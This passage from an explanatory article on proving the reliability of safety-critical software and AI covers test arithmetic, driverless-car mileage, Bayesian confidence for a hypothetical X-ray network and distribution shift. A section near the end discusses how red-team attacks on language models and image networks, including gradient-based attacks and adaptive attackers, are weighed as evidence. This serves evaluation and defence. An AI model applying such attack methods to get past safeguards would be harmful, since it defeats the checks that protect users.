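That is how long testers should expect to wait for a single failure. They can shorten the wait by running several copies at once.

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even these times are too short for a convincing result, because a single failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate. By the rule of three, testers would have to run the system three times as long without a failure to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. Butler and Finelli add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive equipment.

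Butler and Finelli find an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely. The amount of testing depends on the number of inputs, and a flight-control program receives ten or more a second. A system that received one input a month, and that testers could run at ten inputs a second, would need only 16 days of testing to reach the same target. The X-ray network is closer to this case than to flight control. At a tenth of a second per scan, a computer could read all 300,000 scans in about eight hours. However, Butler and Finelli warn that somebody also has to determine whether each answer is correct, which can take much longer than running the program. The hospital's main constraint is the supply of correctly labelled scans showing collapsed lungs.

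Testing would still take too long if testers repaired each fault they found and extrapolated the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed bugs. Each removal cut it by a factor of about four on average, and at that rate the program would reach the target after 23 removals. But each bug is rarer than the one before, and finding the 23rd would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

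*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains the pattern. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain are harder to find and improve reliability less when removed. In the paper's example, a military control program, total testing time after 40 repairs was 22 times the predicted time to the next failure. After 130 repairs, it was 70 times. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time. Wiesbrock doubts that neural networks can be repaired in the usual sense, since nobody can find where in the network the error arose.

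Another hope is redundancy, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the system takes a vote. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can justify the assumption that the versions fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for more than one version, just as some were hard for both the network and the radiologist. Suppose one collapsed lung in ten is faint, and each of two networks misses half of the faint ones and none of the rest. Each network then misses 5% of collapsed lungs. If their failures were independent, both would miss 0.25%. But even if their misses are independent among the faint cases, both miss 2.5%, ten times as many.

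### What a clean record is worth

Littlewood and Strigini also ask what an observer should expect after a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. If the observer began with no opinion about its failure rate, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without failure is 50%, and the chance that it will run a billion is about one in a million. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours would require a billion failure-free hours of testing first. Anyone who claims better odds from the same testing must have started with a strong belief in the program, and that belief needs its own evidence.

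They found the other kinds of evidence weak, including a company's past success. If its previous eight products all met a target of one in a billion and nothing else is known, the probability that the ninth will is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%, which leaves a one-in-ten chance that it falls short. Combining a good history with a failure-free test helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed.

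Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and thought it still held. Cheaper computers had made it possible to simulate far more test cases, but the main doubts are then about the simulator and the program that checks the results. They held that the level of reliability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing someone is willing to pay for. They rejected the fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that other writers had attributed to them.

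Some engineers conclude from these results that probabilities make no sense for design faults and that asking for them invites self-deception. Others cite the same calculations to defend certifying software by the quality of its development process, with no failure rate at all. Littlewood and Strigini disagree with both, because without probabilities nobody can argue about which process makes accidents rarer. They also point out that careful development is mainly evidence that a program may have no faults, rather than that it fails at some low rate. Such evidence is of little use for a network that reads X-rays, since everyone expects it to make some errors.

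Airliners controlled by software have been very safe, which is the strongest argument against this pessimism. Strigini (2025) acknowledges their record but recalls that Littlewood was asking in the 1980s how Airbus had gone from requiring a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ to claiming it as fact. The safety record comes from years of passenger flights made after the decision to trust the software.

### How far a driverless car has to drive

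In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how many miles driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the rule of three gives 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, no developer had driven more than about 1.3 million miles, and Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions about safety.

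A real fleet will eventually have a fatal crash, and the distance required then grows quickly. To estimate the death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, a tester has to observe (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The table also gives the distances for less serious outcomes, all at the same confidence level. Its last row shows how far a fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive to have an 80% chance of showing that it is safer.

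| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles to match it, with no failure | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to estimate it within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Showing a 5% reduction in the death rate would take 215 billion miles of driving. Showing a large reduction would take far fewer. Kalra and Paddock also note that the human benchmark changes over time, having fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. They concluded that developers could not establish the cars' safety by test-driving them before sale.

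### Waymo's record

Waymo, the successor to Google's project, runs a driverless taxi service and publishes its mileage and crashes. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel through June 2026: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The total is close to RAND's first figure, but RAND was asking how much evidence was needed before release, and Waymo gathered these miles while already carrying the public.

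The table compares Waymo's crashes with those expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
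| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | −86% |

The gap between Waymo and human drivers is large enough that the small count of three serious crashes doesn't matter much. Even if Waymo had been lucky and its true average for this distance were nine serious crashes, it would still have about 85% fewer than human drivers do.

The comparison depends on the human benchmark. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so Waymo adjusts the human rate to the districts where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers don't include it. Waymo also raises the human injury rate on the assumption that drivers fail to report 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%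 instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't apply this correction to the benchmark for serious injuries.

### What the miles show about deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human driving over the same distance would have resulted in about three deaths. The next table applies the calculation from the X-ray test to different numbers of fatal crashes.

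| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Upper limit per 100 million miles | Total miles needed to get below 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 711 million |

Waymo's cars were involved in at least two fatal crashes in 2025. In January, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo and was then struck by another car. Waymo's comparisons count crashes regardless of fault, and so do the figures for human drivers. Two fatal crashes are so few that Waymo's true rate could be twice the national rate or several times lower.

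The national rate is a rough benchmark. It covers motorways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets. It also counts deaths, whereas a fleet's record counts its own vehicles that were in fatal crashes. Waymo uses ordinary crashes to show that mixing units can be misleading. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle.

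Waymo's cars don't speed, drink or get distracted. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Together with the fall in serious injuries, this indirect evidence makes it likely that Waymo's cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do. This isn't proof, because a driverless car could avoid the usual human mistakes and still have a rare and deadly fault of its own.

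### Objections to counting miles

Koopman (2025), a specialist in automated-vehicle safety, listed several weaknesses of the mileage argument in a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. One is that each software update may invalidate the experience gathered before it, and updates perhaps come weekly. Waymo, which pools the miles from all its software versions, replies that researchers do the same for other safety technology, such as automatic braking, and that it checks each new version separately before release.

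Quartz reports that Waymo's fleet had driven more than 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, so it was driving about 4 million miles a week that spring. Human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. A new version would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show on its own record that it causes fewer, so a version replaced after a week would not drive enough. The record pooled across versions is good evidence about Waymo's engineering over several years, but weaker evidence about the version on the road today.

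Quartz also reports the objections that the cars drive only on city streets mapped in advance and that most of the analysis comes from Waymo or its partners. Because of the first, the claim applies only to places like those where Waymo already operates. The second is less serious than it would be for most companies, because Waymo has to report its crashes to the federal road-safety agency, it publishes the data behind its comparisons, and journals have reviewed its methods. Outsiders can repeat the analysis, though they still depend on Waymo for the mileage.

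Koopman also worries that risk can be concentrated in particular situations, which an average hides. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing to let children on or off. Austin's school district had counted at least 19 cases, including some after Waymo changed the software to prevent them. No child was hurt, so the cases don't appear in the injury figures, and 19 events in millions of miles hardly affect any average. For a child crossing the road, the relevant rate is failures per stopped bus, and the same situation could trigger the same failure again.

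The X-ray network could have a similar weakness. Suppose it missed every collapsed lung in patients with a certain implant, and such patients made up one in 2,000 of the positive scans. A test with 3,000 positive scans would have about a 22% chance of including none of these patients. The network could then detect every collapsed lung in the test but later miss the condition in every patient with the implant.

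### Combining proof with sampling

Proving part of the result can reduce the number of tests needed. Ray and Thakkar do this for ordinary programs with a tool called DiSE. A program's branches, such as "if x is at least 50", divide the possible inputs into regions. In their example, a safety monitor receives mostly small numbers and can fail only when the number is 50 or more.

1. The tool runs the program on a few random inputs. Nearly all are below 50, follow the same branch and give the right answer.
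2. A solver, which is a program that checks logical statements, proves that every input below 50 does the same. These inputs make up 99.43% of actual use.
3. For the remaining 0.57% the solver can't reach a conclusion, so the tool draws random inputs from that region only. Each is about 175 times as informative as one drawn from all inputs.
4. The tool adds up the remaining uncertainty from both sources and stops when it is small enough.

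If w is the share of use that remains unproved, the rule of three becomes

n ≈ 3w/p

Sampling alone takes 3 billion runs to show that a failure rate is below one in a billion. If the solver settles all but a thousandth of the inputs, 3 million runs are enough, and 3,000 are enough if it settles all but a millionth. No sampling is necessary when the unsettled fraction, w, is smaller than the target failure rate, p.

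These savings are calculated rather than measured. In experiments on programs with rare failures confined to a small region, DiSE needed up to a hundred times fewer runs than plain sampling. On 126 programs from a public competition, DiSE gave the narrower range on 64 and plain sampling on 62. DiSE also found the exact failure rate for 59 programs, which sampling cannot do.

Ray and Thakkar didn't test neural networks. The approach could plausibly suit small ones such as the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, since engineers can also simulate realistic encounters for them. A large image classifier meets almost none of the conditions the method relies on. DiSE's solver works with whole numbers, but networks calculate with fractions. As with other proofs about image networks, there would also be too many cases to check and no definition of a collapsed lung in terms of pixels.

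The share w is also a problem. DiSE assumes that the inputs vary independently and that their distribution is known exactly, but neighbouring pixels in an X-ray are closely related, and no formula gives the probability that a particular scan will arrive at the hospital. Certificates for scans already checked would cover almost none of future patients' scans, so w stays close to 1 and the hospital still needs about 3,000 collapsed-lung cases without a miss.

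## From test results to a belief about the failure rate

A clean test rules out high failure rates, but a hospital deciding whether to use a network would rather know the probability that the network meets its target. Bayesian inference can give that probability if the evaluator supplies a prior. The evaluator multiplies the prior probability of each possible failure rate by the probability of the test results at that rate, then rescales the products to add up to 1, which gives the posterior.

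The hypothetical hospital reads 100,000 scans a year, so a failure rate of 0.0001 per scan would mean ten missed collapsed lungs a year, and a rate of 0.00001 would mean one.

### Updating with the beta distribution

If the failure rate is p, a particular sequence of n independent trials with k failures has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Statisticians often choose a prior of the same shape, called a beta distribution. Beta(u, v) gives each rate p a weight proportional to pᵘ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵛ⁻¹, so multiplying the two expressions only changes the exponents:

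Beta(u, v) before the test becomes Beta(u + k, v + n − k) after it

The update adds the number of failures, k, to u and the number of successes, n − k, to v. The posterior mean is (u + k)/(u + v + n).

Suppose the network reads 30,000 scans without a miss. A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats all failure rates as equally probable, then becomes Beta(1, 30,001), and 95% of that distribution lies below 0.00010, almost the same limit as the rule of three gives. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), is another standard choice for people who don't want to express an opinion. It puts more weight on rates near 0 and near 1, and after the same 30,000 scans its 95% limit is 0.000064.

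The second limit is more than a third lower, although the evidence about the network is the same. If the network had missed 30 of the scans, the limits would have been 0.00136 and 0.00134, and the choice of prior would hardly have mattered. With no failures, very low rates all fit the data almost equally well, so how probable each of them is depends largely on the prior.

Neither prior reflects a sensible view of the network. The uniform prior gives an even chance that the network misses a collapsed lung on more than half of all scans, which is impossible when only one scan in a hundred shows the condition. It gives one chance in 10,000 that the failure rate is below 0.0001, while the Jeffreys prior gives 64 in 10,000. An evaluator could choose a more favourable beta prior, but could easily assume too much. Starting from Beta(1, 10,001) has the same effect as starting from the uniform prior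 and adding 10,000 imaginary scans with no failures.

Engineers can instead base the prior on evidence. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) uses pre-deployment tests to set a prior for how reliably a machine-learning perception system disengages when it should, then updates it with data from operation.

An overall failure rate can also hide a higher rate in one group of scans. If 1% of the 30,000 scans came from the hospital's old portable machine, updating on those 300 scans alone gives a 95% limit of about 1%, a hundred times the overall limit. The 300 scans would include only about three collapsed lungs, so a lack of failures on them is very weak evidence that the model can detect collapsed lungs with that machine. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for safety-relevant machine-learning components, models a separate failure probability for each situation.

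### Conservative Bayesian inference

An evaluator can rarely defend a full prior distribution for the failure rate, but may be able to defend a single prior belief, such as 90% confidence that the rate is at most 0.00001. Infinitely many prior distributions are consistent with that belief. Conservative Bayesian inference uses whichever of them gives the posterior least favourable to the claim.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced the method with a simple case. An expert is 99% sure that a system fails no more than 0.05% of the times it has to act. The least favourable prior assigns 99% probability to a failure rate of exactly 0.05% and 1% to a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next occasion is then 1.05%, nearly all of it from the 1% of doubt. Fifty occasions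 without a failure rule out the system that always fails and reduce the worst-case chance of failure on the next occasion to 0.057%.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extended the method to records that contain failures. Their theorem gives the least confidence that an evaluator can have in a claim that p is no higher than some bound b. It needs three more numbers:

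- g is the engineering goal, a rate lower than b that the developers tried to reach.
- θ is the evaluator's prior confidence that p is at most g.
- m is the best failure rate that anyone could achieve.

The confidence that p ≤ b is then at least

θL₁ / (θL₁ + (1 − θ)L₂)

L₁ is the lowest probability of the observed record at any rate from m to g, and L₂ is the highest probability of the record at any rate above b. The calculation therefore uses the rate that fits the record worst if the network is as good as hoped, and the unacceptable rate that fits it best if it isn't. Rates between g and b would also satisfy the claim, but the evaluator has stated no belief in them, so the least favourable prior gives them no weight.

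When there are no failures, L₁ is (1 − g)ⁿ and L₂ is (1 − b)ⁿ. Suppose the hospital is 90% confident that its network's failure rate is at most 0.00001 and wants to be 99% confident that the rate is below 0.0001.

1. Before testing, the odds in favour of the claim are 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1.
2. Each clean scan multiplies the odds by (1 − 0.00001)/(1 − 0.0001), which is about 1.00009.
3. A confidence of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, so the scans have to multiply the odds by 11. That takes about 26,600 clean scans, or just over three months at the hospital.

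The number depends heavily on the prior confidence.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 0.00001 | Clean scans needed for 99% confidence that it is below 0.0001 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 75,500 |
| 50% | 51,100 |
| 90% | 26,600 |
| 95% | 18,300 |

A classical 99% bound takes about 46,000 clean scans, whatever anyone believed beforehand. That is 19,400 more than the Bayesian figure, but the difference is not a saving, because the two methods define confidence differently. Classical confidence describes how reliably the test fails bad networks, while Bayesian confidence is the probability that this network's failure rate is below 0.0001, given the record and the prior. After 46,000 clean scans, the conservative Bayesian confidence is 99.8% for someone who started at 90%, but only 87.5% for someone who started at 10%.

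Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for driverless cars. RAND had calculated that a car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is as safe as human drivers. In Zhao's analysis, an assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, and one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

With this method, the evaluator can never claim a failure rate below the goal g, however many clean scans the network reads, because the stated belief gives no reason to think the rate is lower.

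No single prior is conservative for every purpose. Zhao and colleagues took the least favourable prior for estimating the expected failure rate and used it to calculate confidence in a bound, which gave an overly optimistic result. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) likewise concludes that whether a prior is conservative depends on the observations, the justified beliefs, the statistical model and the claim.

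### What one miss does to the posterior

If the hospital goes on testing for a full year and gets 100,000 clean scans, the odds are about 73,000 to 1 and the confidence is over 99.99%. Suppose instead that the network missed one collapsed lung during the year, and that the best achievable rate, m, is one in 100 million, or one miss in a thousand years.

One miss in 100,000 scans is exactly what the goal of 0.00001 would lead anyone to expect. But the theorem uses the acceptable rate that explains the record worst, and that is now m. If the network were good enough to miss only one collapsed lung in a thousand years, a miss in its first year would be a freak event. The calculation goes as follows:

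- At a rate of one in 100 million, the record has a probability of 10⁻⁸ × 0.999, or about 1.0 × 10⁻⁸.
- At a rate of 0.0001, it has a probability of 10⁻⁴ × 0.000045, or about 4.5 × 10⁻⁹.
- The record is therefore about 2.2 times as probable under the good rate, and the odds are 9 × 2.2, or about 20 to 1.

After the miss, the confidence falls to about 95%. Getting back to 99% takes about 16,000 more clean scans, and getting back to where it would have been without the miss takes about 82,000. With a uniform prior, the confidence after the same miss would have been 99.95%.

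| Prior confidence | After 100,000 scans with no miss | After 100,000 scans with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | 20% |
| 50% | 99.99% | 69% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 95% |

People who disagreed about the network beforehand would all be at least 99.9% confident in it after a year without a miss. If it missed even once, their original views would determine what they concluded.

The result also depends on m, the best achievable failure rate, which nobody can measure. If m were one in a billion, the confidence after one miss would be 66%. If it were one in a million, the confidence would be 99.9%. For cars, Zhao and colleagues set m at 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile. If one death occurred, an assessor who was initially 90% confident would need 3.9 billion miles of driving to show with 95% confidence that a car causes fewer than 4.12 deaths per billion miles. An assessor with a uniform prior would need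 1.15 billion miles.

One fair objection is that nobody believes a network's failure rate must be either one in 100 million or exactly one in 10,000. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, reply that nobody has to believe this, because the evaluator's evidence doesn't rule it out and anyone who did believe it would be entitled to the resulting doubts. An evaluator who finds the conclusion too harsh can add evidence that rules out such beliefs, for example by showing that no network of this kind could do better than one miss in a million scans.

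### Where the prior confidence comes from

For conventional software, Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with how often similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be safe after long use. Simulation and mathematical verification of parts of the system can add to this evidence. For driverless cars, they put most hope in a separate safety subsystem that contains no machine learning and does something simple, such as stopping the car. Engineers can verify it by established methods, and it could justify high confidence in the whole car even if the network can't.

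Even for conventional software, experts may disagree about what failure rate the evidence supports. In the early 1990s, the protection software of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor was supposed to fail on no more than one occasion in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues recount that the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, even though that evidence included analysis of the finished program and of how it was produced. A review then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware backup could be relied on more. The regulators accepted that figure, and extensive testing later supported it.

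A sceptic would say that the hospital has much less evidence for its 90%. To base that figure on history, the hospital would need to find comparable networks that had missed no more than one collapsed lung in 1,000 over years of monitoring. Proofs don't provide the missing evidence, since they show that an answer is stable, not that it is right. Test scans can support a prior, but the hospital would count them twice if it also included them in the 26,600. That leaves expert judgement, and Bishop and colleagues warn that experts are very poor at estimating the extreme tails of a distribution.

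Bishop and colleagues also distinguish two reasons for confidence. An expert may think that a very simple, partly verified program could be completely free of faults. Another may know that a program is too complex to be correct but still expect it to fail extremely rarely. Bishop and colleagues think experts would be more comfortable with the first judgement, but experts can make only the second about a neural network. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, say that nobody can expect driving software based on machine learning to be fault-free.

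The sceptic is largely right about a network that works alone. A network that reads X-rays has no equivalent of the simple subsystem that stops the car, and the closest substitute is a radiologist who checks the scans. But the method is still useful with a weak prior. Salako and Muhammad advise evaluators to repeat the calculation for every prior confidence that is reasonably defensible. Someone who starts out 10% confident in the X-ray network reaches 99% confidence after 75,500 scans without a miss, which takes about nine months. If the hospital is willing to wait that long and the network misses nothing, the hospital doesn't have to settle whether 10% or 90% is the right starting point.

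### When the trials are not independent

All of these calculations treat each scan as an independent trial. Salako and Zhao studied what happens if an evaluator slightly doubts this. In their model, a failure may be more likely after another failure, and a success after another success. In the extreme case, every result matches the first, so a network that fails on 10% of scans has a 90% chance of processing any number of them without a failure.

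A long clean record fits this extreme case very well, but as the record grows, it fits a good network less and less well. A network with a failure rate of 0.00001 has a 37% chance of reading 100,000 scans without a miss, but less than a 1% chance of reading 500,000 without one. So if the evaluator gives even a little weight to dependence, further clean results will eventually lower the evaluator's confidence.

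The next table shows the effect in the hospital's example. It uses Salako and Zhao's formula and assumes that the hospital is still 90% confident in the network but also sees a 1% chance that the results depend on each other.

| Clean scans | Confidence if trials are independent | Confidence with a 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 26,600 | 99% | 97.7% |
| 50,000 | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 97.1% |
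| 500,000 | practically 100% | 38% |

If the hospital has this doubt, it never reaches 99% confidence. Salako and Zhao give their own example of a system that had passed 100,000 tests. If the tests were independent, the evaluator could be 99% confident that the failure rate was below 0.000047. If the evaluator had a prior belief of 0.35% that the tests were positively correlated, the bound rose to 0.1, more than 2,000 times higher.

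The fall in confidence doesn't occur if the system might be completely free of faults, because a clean record of any length fits that possibility perfectly, but this doesn't help with a neural network. An occasional failure can also prevent the fall. A single failure among many correct answers shows that results don't all follow the first one, so some records with a few failures eventually support more confidence than a spotless record does.

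Evaluators should look for causes of dependence between test results and remove them. The X-ray network reads each scan separately and keeps no memory between scans, so dependence would have to come from the scans or from the people checking the answers. A run of easy cases could cause it, as could a labelling procedure that never detects a certain kind of missed diagnosis. Shuffling the scans breaks up runs, but it doesn't help if the whole collection is too easy or if the labels are wrong.

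### When the network changes

If the developers retrain the network after 26,600 clean scans, the hospital may not want to start again from nothing. A second theorem by Zhao and colleagues allows an evaluator to reuse the old record, given a stated confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Applied to the hospital, with the same goal and prior as before, it gives these figures for returning to 99%:

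| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New clean scans needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 10,000 |
| 95% | 24,000 |
| 90% | 31,700 |

The last figure is higher than the 26,600 that a new assessment would take. Zhao and colleagues found the same apparent paradox for cars. After 69 million clean miles with one version, an evaluator who is 99% confident that the next version is no worse needs another 19 million miles, and one who is 80% confident needs another 170 million. A new assessment would take less testing because it would start with 90% confidence that the new version itself meets the goal, whereas here the evaluator believes only that the new version is probably no worse than the old.

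A very long record can also be less useful than a shorter one. If the old network had read a million scans without a miss, someone 99% confident that the update is no worse would need about 112,000 new scans without a miss, instead of 10,000. Such a record is most probable if the old network was far better than its goal. The least favourable prior assigns that possibility entirely to the 1% of cases in which the new network is worse, so the long record increases the small initial doubt about the update. This is an extreme reading of the evidence, but it shows that relying on the update being no worse is risky when the old network was exceptionally good.

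The same theorem applies when an unchanged system moves to a new place. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) develops the idea for driverless cars, using the example of a car tested in autumn and winter and then driven in spring and summer.

Companies testing driverless cars report how often a human driver has to take over, and that number has tended to fall as the cars improved. Zhao and colleagues think extrapolating such trends is useful for planning tests but not for judging safety. The number depends on how alert the drivers are and how much they trust the car, and they may become less ready to step in as the car improves. An update can also make a car worse, and this will not show in the trend until the next failure.

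### Records that leave out the type of failure

Some records give only the total number of failures, without separating misses from false alarms. Salako and Muhammad show that ignoring the type of failure can make a cautious-looking claim too optimistic, though evaluators might expect it at worst to waste some information.

The missing detail makes no difference when there are no failures, but it can after one. Suppose the claim of 0.0001 now covers false alarms as well as misses, and the hospital has its year with one failure in 100,000 scans. If the record shows only "one failure", the confidence is 95%, as before. But if the hospital looks up the case and finds a missed collapsed lung, a sceptic can argue that almost all of a good network's few errors might be false alarms, which would make a miss very surprising. If the best achievable rate is one in 200 million for each type of error,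 the confidence drops to 78%.

If the hospital has no evidence that even a good network must sometimes miss a collapsed lung, the sceptic can say that a good network would never miss one, so this network can't be good. The confidence then drops to zero, and no number of clean scans can restore it. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, an evaluator who knew the type of failure needed about a thousand times as many further successes as one who didn't.

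The evaluator who lacks the detail has made no mathematical error, but the method guarantees the least favourable conclusion only for the evidence that goes into it. When the types of failure are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend running the calculation for every possible combination and reporting the lowest result. With two failures, the combinations are two misses, two false alarms, or one of each.

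Recording the type is the better solution but can be difficult. When a safety monitor makes a car brake and no crash follows, the outcome doesn't show whether braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, usually by simulation. The hospital has a similar problem when a patient receives treatment after an alarm and recovers. Salako and Muhammad also assume in their calculations that these judgements are correct. Their reliability targets are illustrative, so the size of the effect will differ for a real system.

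### What a failed attack is worth

Bayesian updating also applies to tests in which someone tries to break the system. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for language models, but the arithmetic is the same for a network that reads X-rays. Let q₁ be the probability that the attack succeeds on an unsafe system, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds on a safe one. If the attack fails, the odds that the system is safe rise by a factor of

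(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)

If an attack succeeds on 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, a failed attack multiplies the odds that the system is safe by 0.9/0.1, or 9. Someone who thought safe and unsafe were equally probable would now be 90% sure the system is safe. If the attack succeeds on 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones, the factor is 0.15/0.1, or 1.5, and the same person would be only 60% sure. Even five independent failures of this second attack would raise the odds less than one failure of the first, so a high success rate is not enough to make an attack a good test.

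The amount of evidence a hospital needs depends on how harmful each possible mistake would be. If using an unsafe network would be a hundred times as harmful as delaying a safe one, and the hospital starts from even odds that the network is safe, it needs to reach odds of 100 to 1. Three failures of the first attack would be enough, but the second attack would have to fail twelve times.

These have to be separate attempts that start from scratch. Kaur warns that an expert who tries a hundred inputs, adjusting each based on the result of the last, has run only one trial. For the same reason, a thousand steps of projected gradient descent on one scan count as one attack.

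To estimate q₁, testers need a positive control, a system they already know to be unsafe, and must measure how often the attack works on it. Kaur finds that AI companies often build such systems but almost never report the result. For image networks, the control also has to resemble the network under test. Projected gradient descent nearly always succeeds on an undefended network, which makes q₁ look close to 1, but on a vulnerable network with masked gradients it may fail as often as on a safe one. Both success rates are then near zero, so the factor is 1 and the failed attack provides no evidence that the network is safe.

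The other probability, q₀, is harder to measure, because testers would need a network they already know is safe. Kaur suggests using the highest plausible value, which makes the failed attack weaker evidence.

### Why the posterior does not bind an attacker

A posterior for the failure rate applies to inputs like those in the test record. Kaur points out that a test with no failures on inputs from one source does not bound the failure rate on inputs from another, unless something connects the two sources. The inputs on which a network fails may be almost absent from the first source and make up nearly all of the second.

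An attacker is a source of this kind. Suppose the hospital's network has read a million scans without missing a collapsed lung. Starting from a uniform prior, the hospital could be more than 99.99% sure that the network misses one on fewer than one ordinary scan in 100,000. Someone who can edit the image files and compute the network's gradients might still cause a miss on the first attempt, because the million scans are evidence only about p, the failure rate on ordinary scans.

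Failed attacks give information about how often attackers succeed, but only for attackers who use the same methods. An attacker who reads that projected gradient descent failed against the network will try something else.

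## When the patients or the hospital change

A network's test record can stop applying even if nobody attacks the network. The hospital may buy a new scanner, take over a nearby emergency department or change how it confirms a diagnosis. The scans or their correct answers then differ from those in the record. This is called distribution shift, which is a difference between the inputs used to test a system and those it receives in use.

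A new scanner makes the test score misleading for the same reason an attacker does: the score is an average over a mix of inputs that the network no longer receives. But the scanner does not pick out the inputs on which the network fails, and the hospital can at least measure the effect of a shift by checking the network on a sample of its own scans.

### Three kinds of shift

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides shifts into covariate shift, label shift and concept drift. All three can affect the invented X-ray network, which misses 50 of 1,000 collapsed lungs a year.

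Covariate shift is a change in the patients or the images that leaves the right answer for any given image the same. Suppose the network misses 20% of collapsed lungs on scans from the old portable machine and just under 5% on all others. The portable machine takes 1% of the scans, so the overall miss rate is 5%. If a busy winter raises that machine's share to 30%, the overall miss rate rises to 9.4%, and the network misses 94 patients a year instead of 50. It still performs as well as before on each machine.

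Label shift is a change in how common the disease is. If the hospital becomes a trauma centre and 3% of its scans show a collapsed lung, the network misses 150 patients a year at the same 5% miss rate. Its accuracy stays at 97%, so monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal the change. In a clinic where one scan in a thousand shows the condition, misses are rare. But only 3% of the network's alarms there are correct, compared with 24% at the original hospital, so doctors may soon start to ignore the network.

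Concept drift is a change in the right answer for the same image. Suppose the hospital begins to confirm diagnoses with CT scans, which reveal 200 small collapses a year that radiologists used to read as clear. If the network marks all 200 as clear, it now misses 250 of 1,200 cases, or 21%, even though the patients, the X-rays and the network have not changed.

### Networks that recognised the hospital

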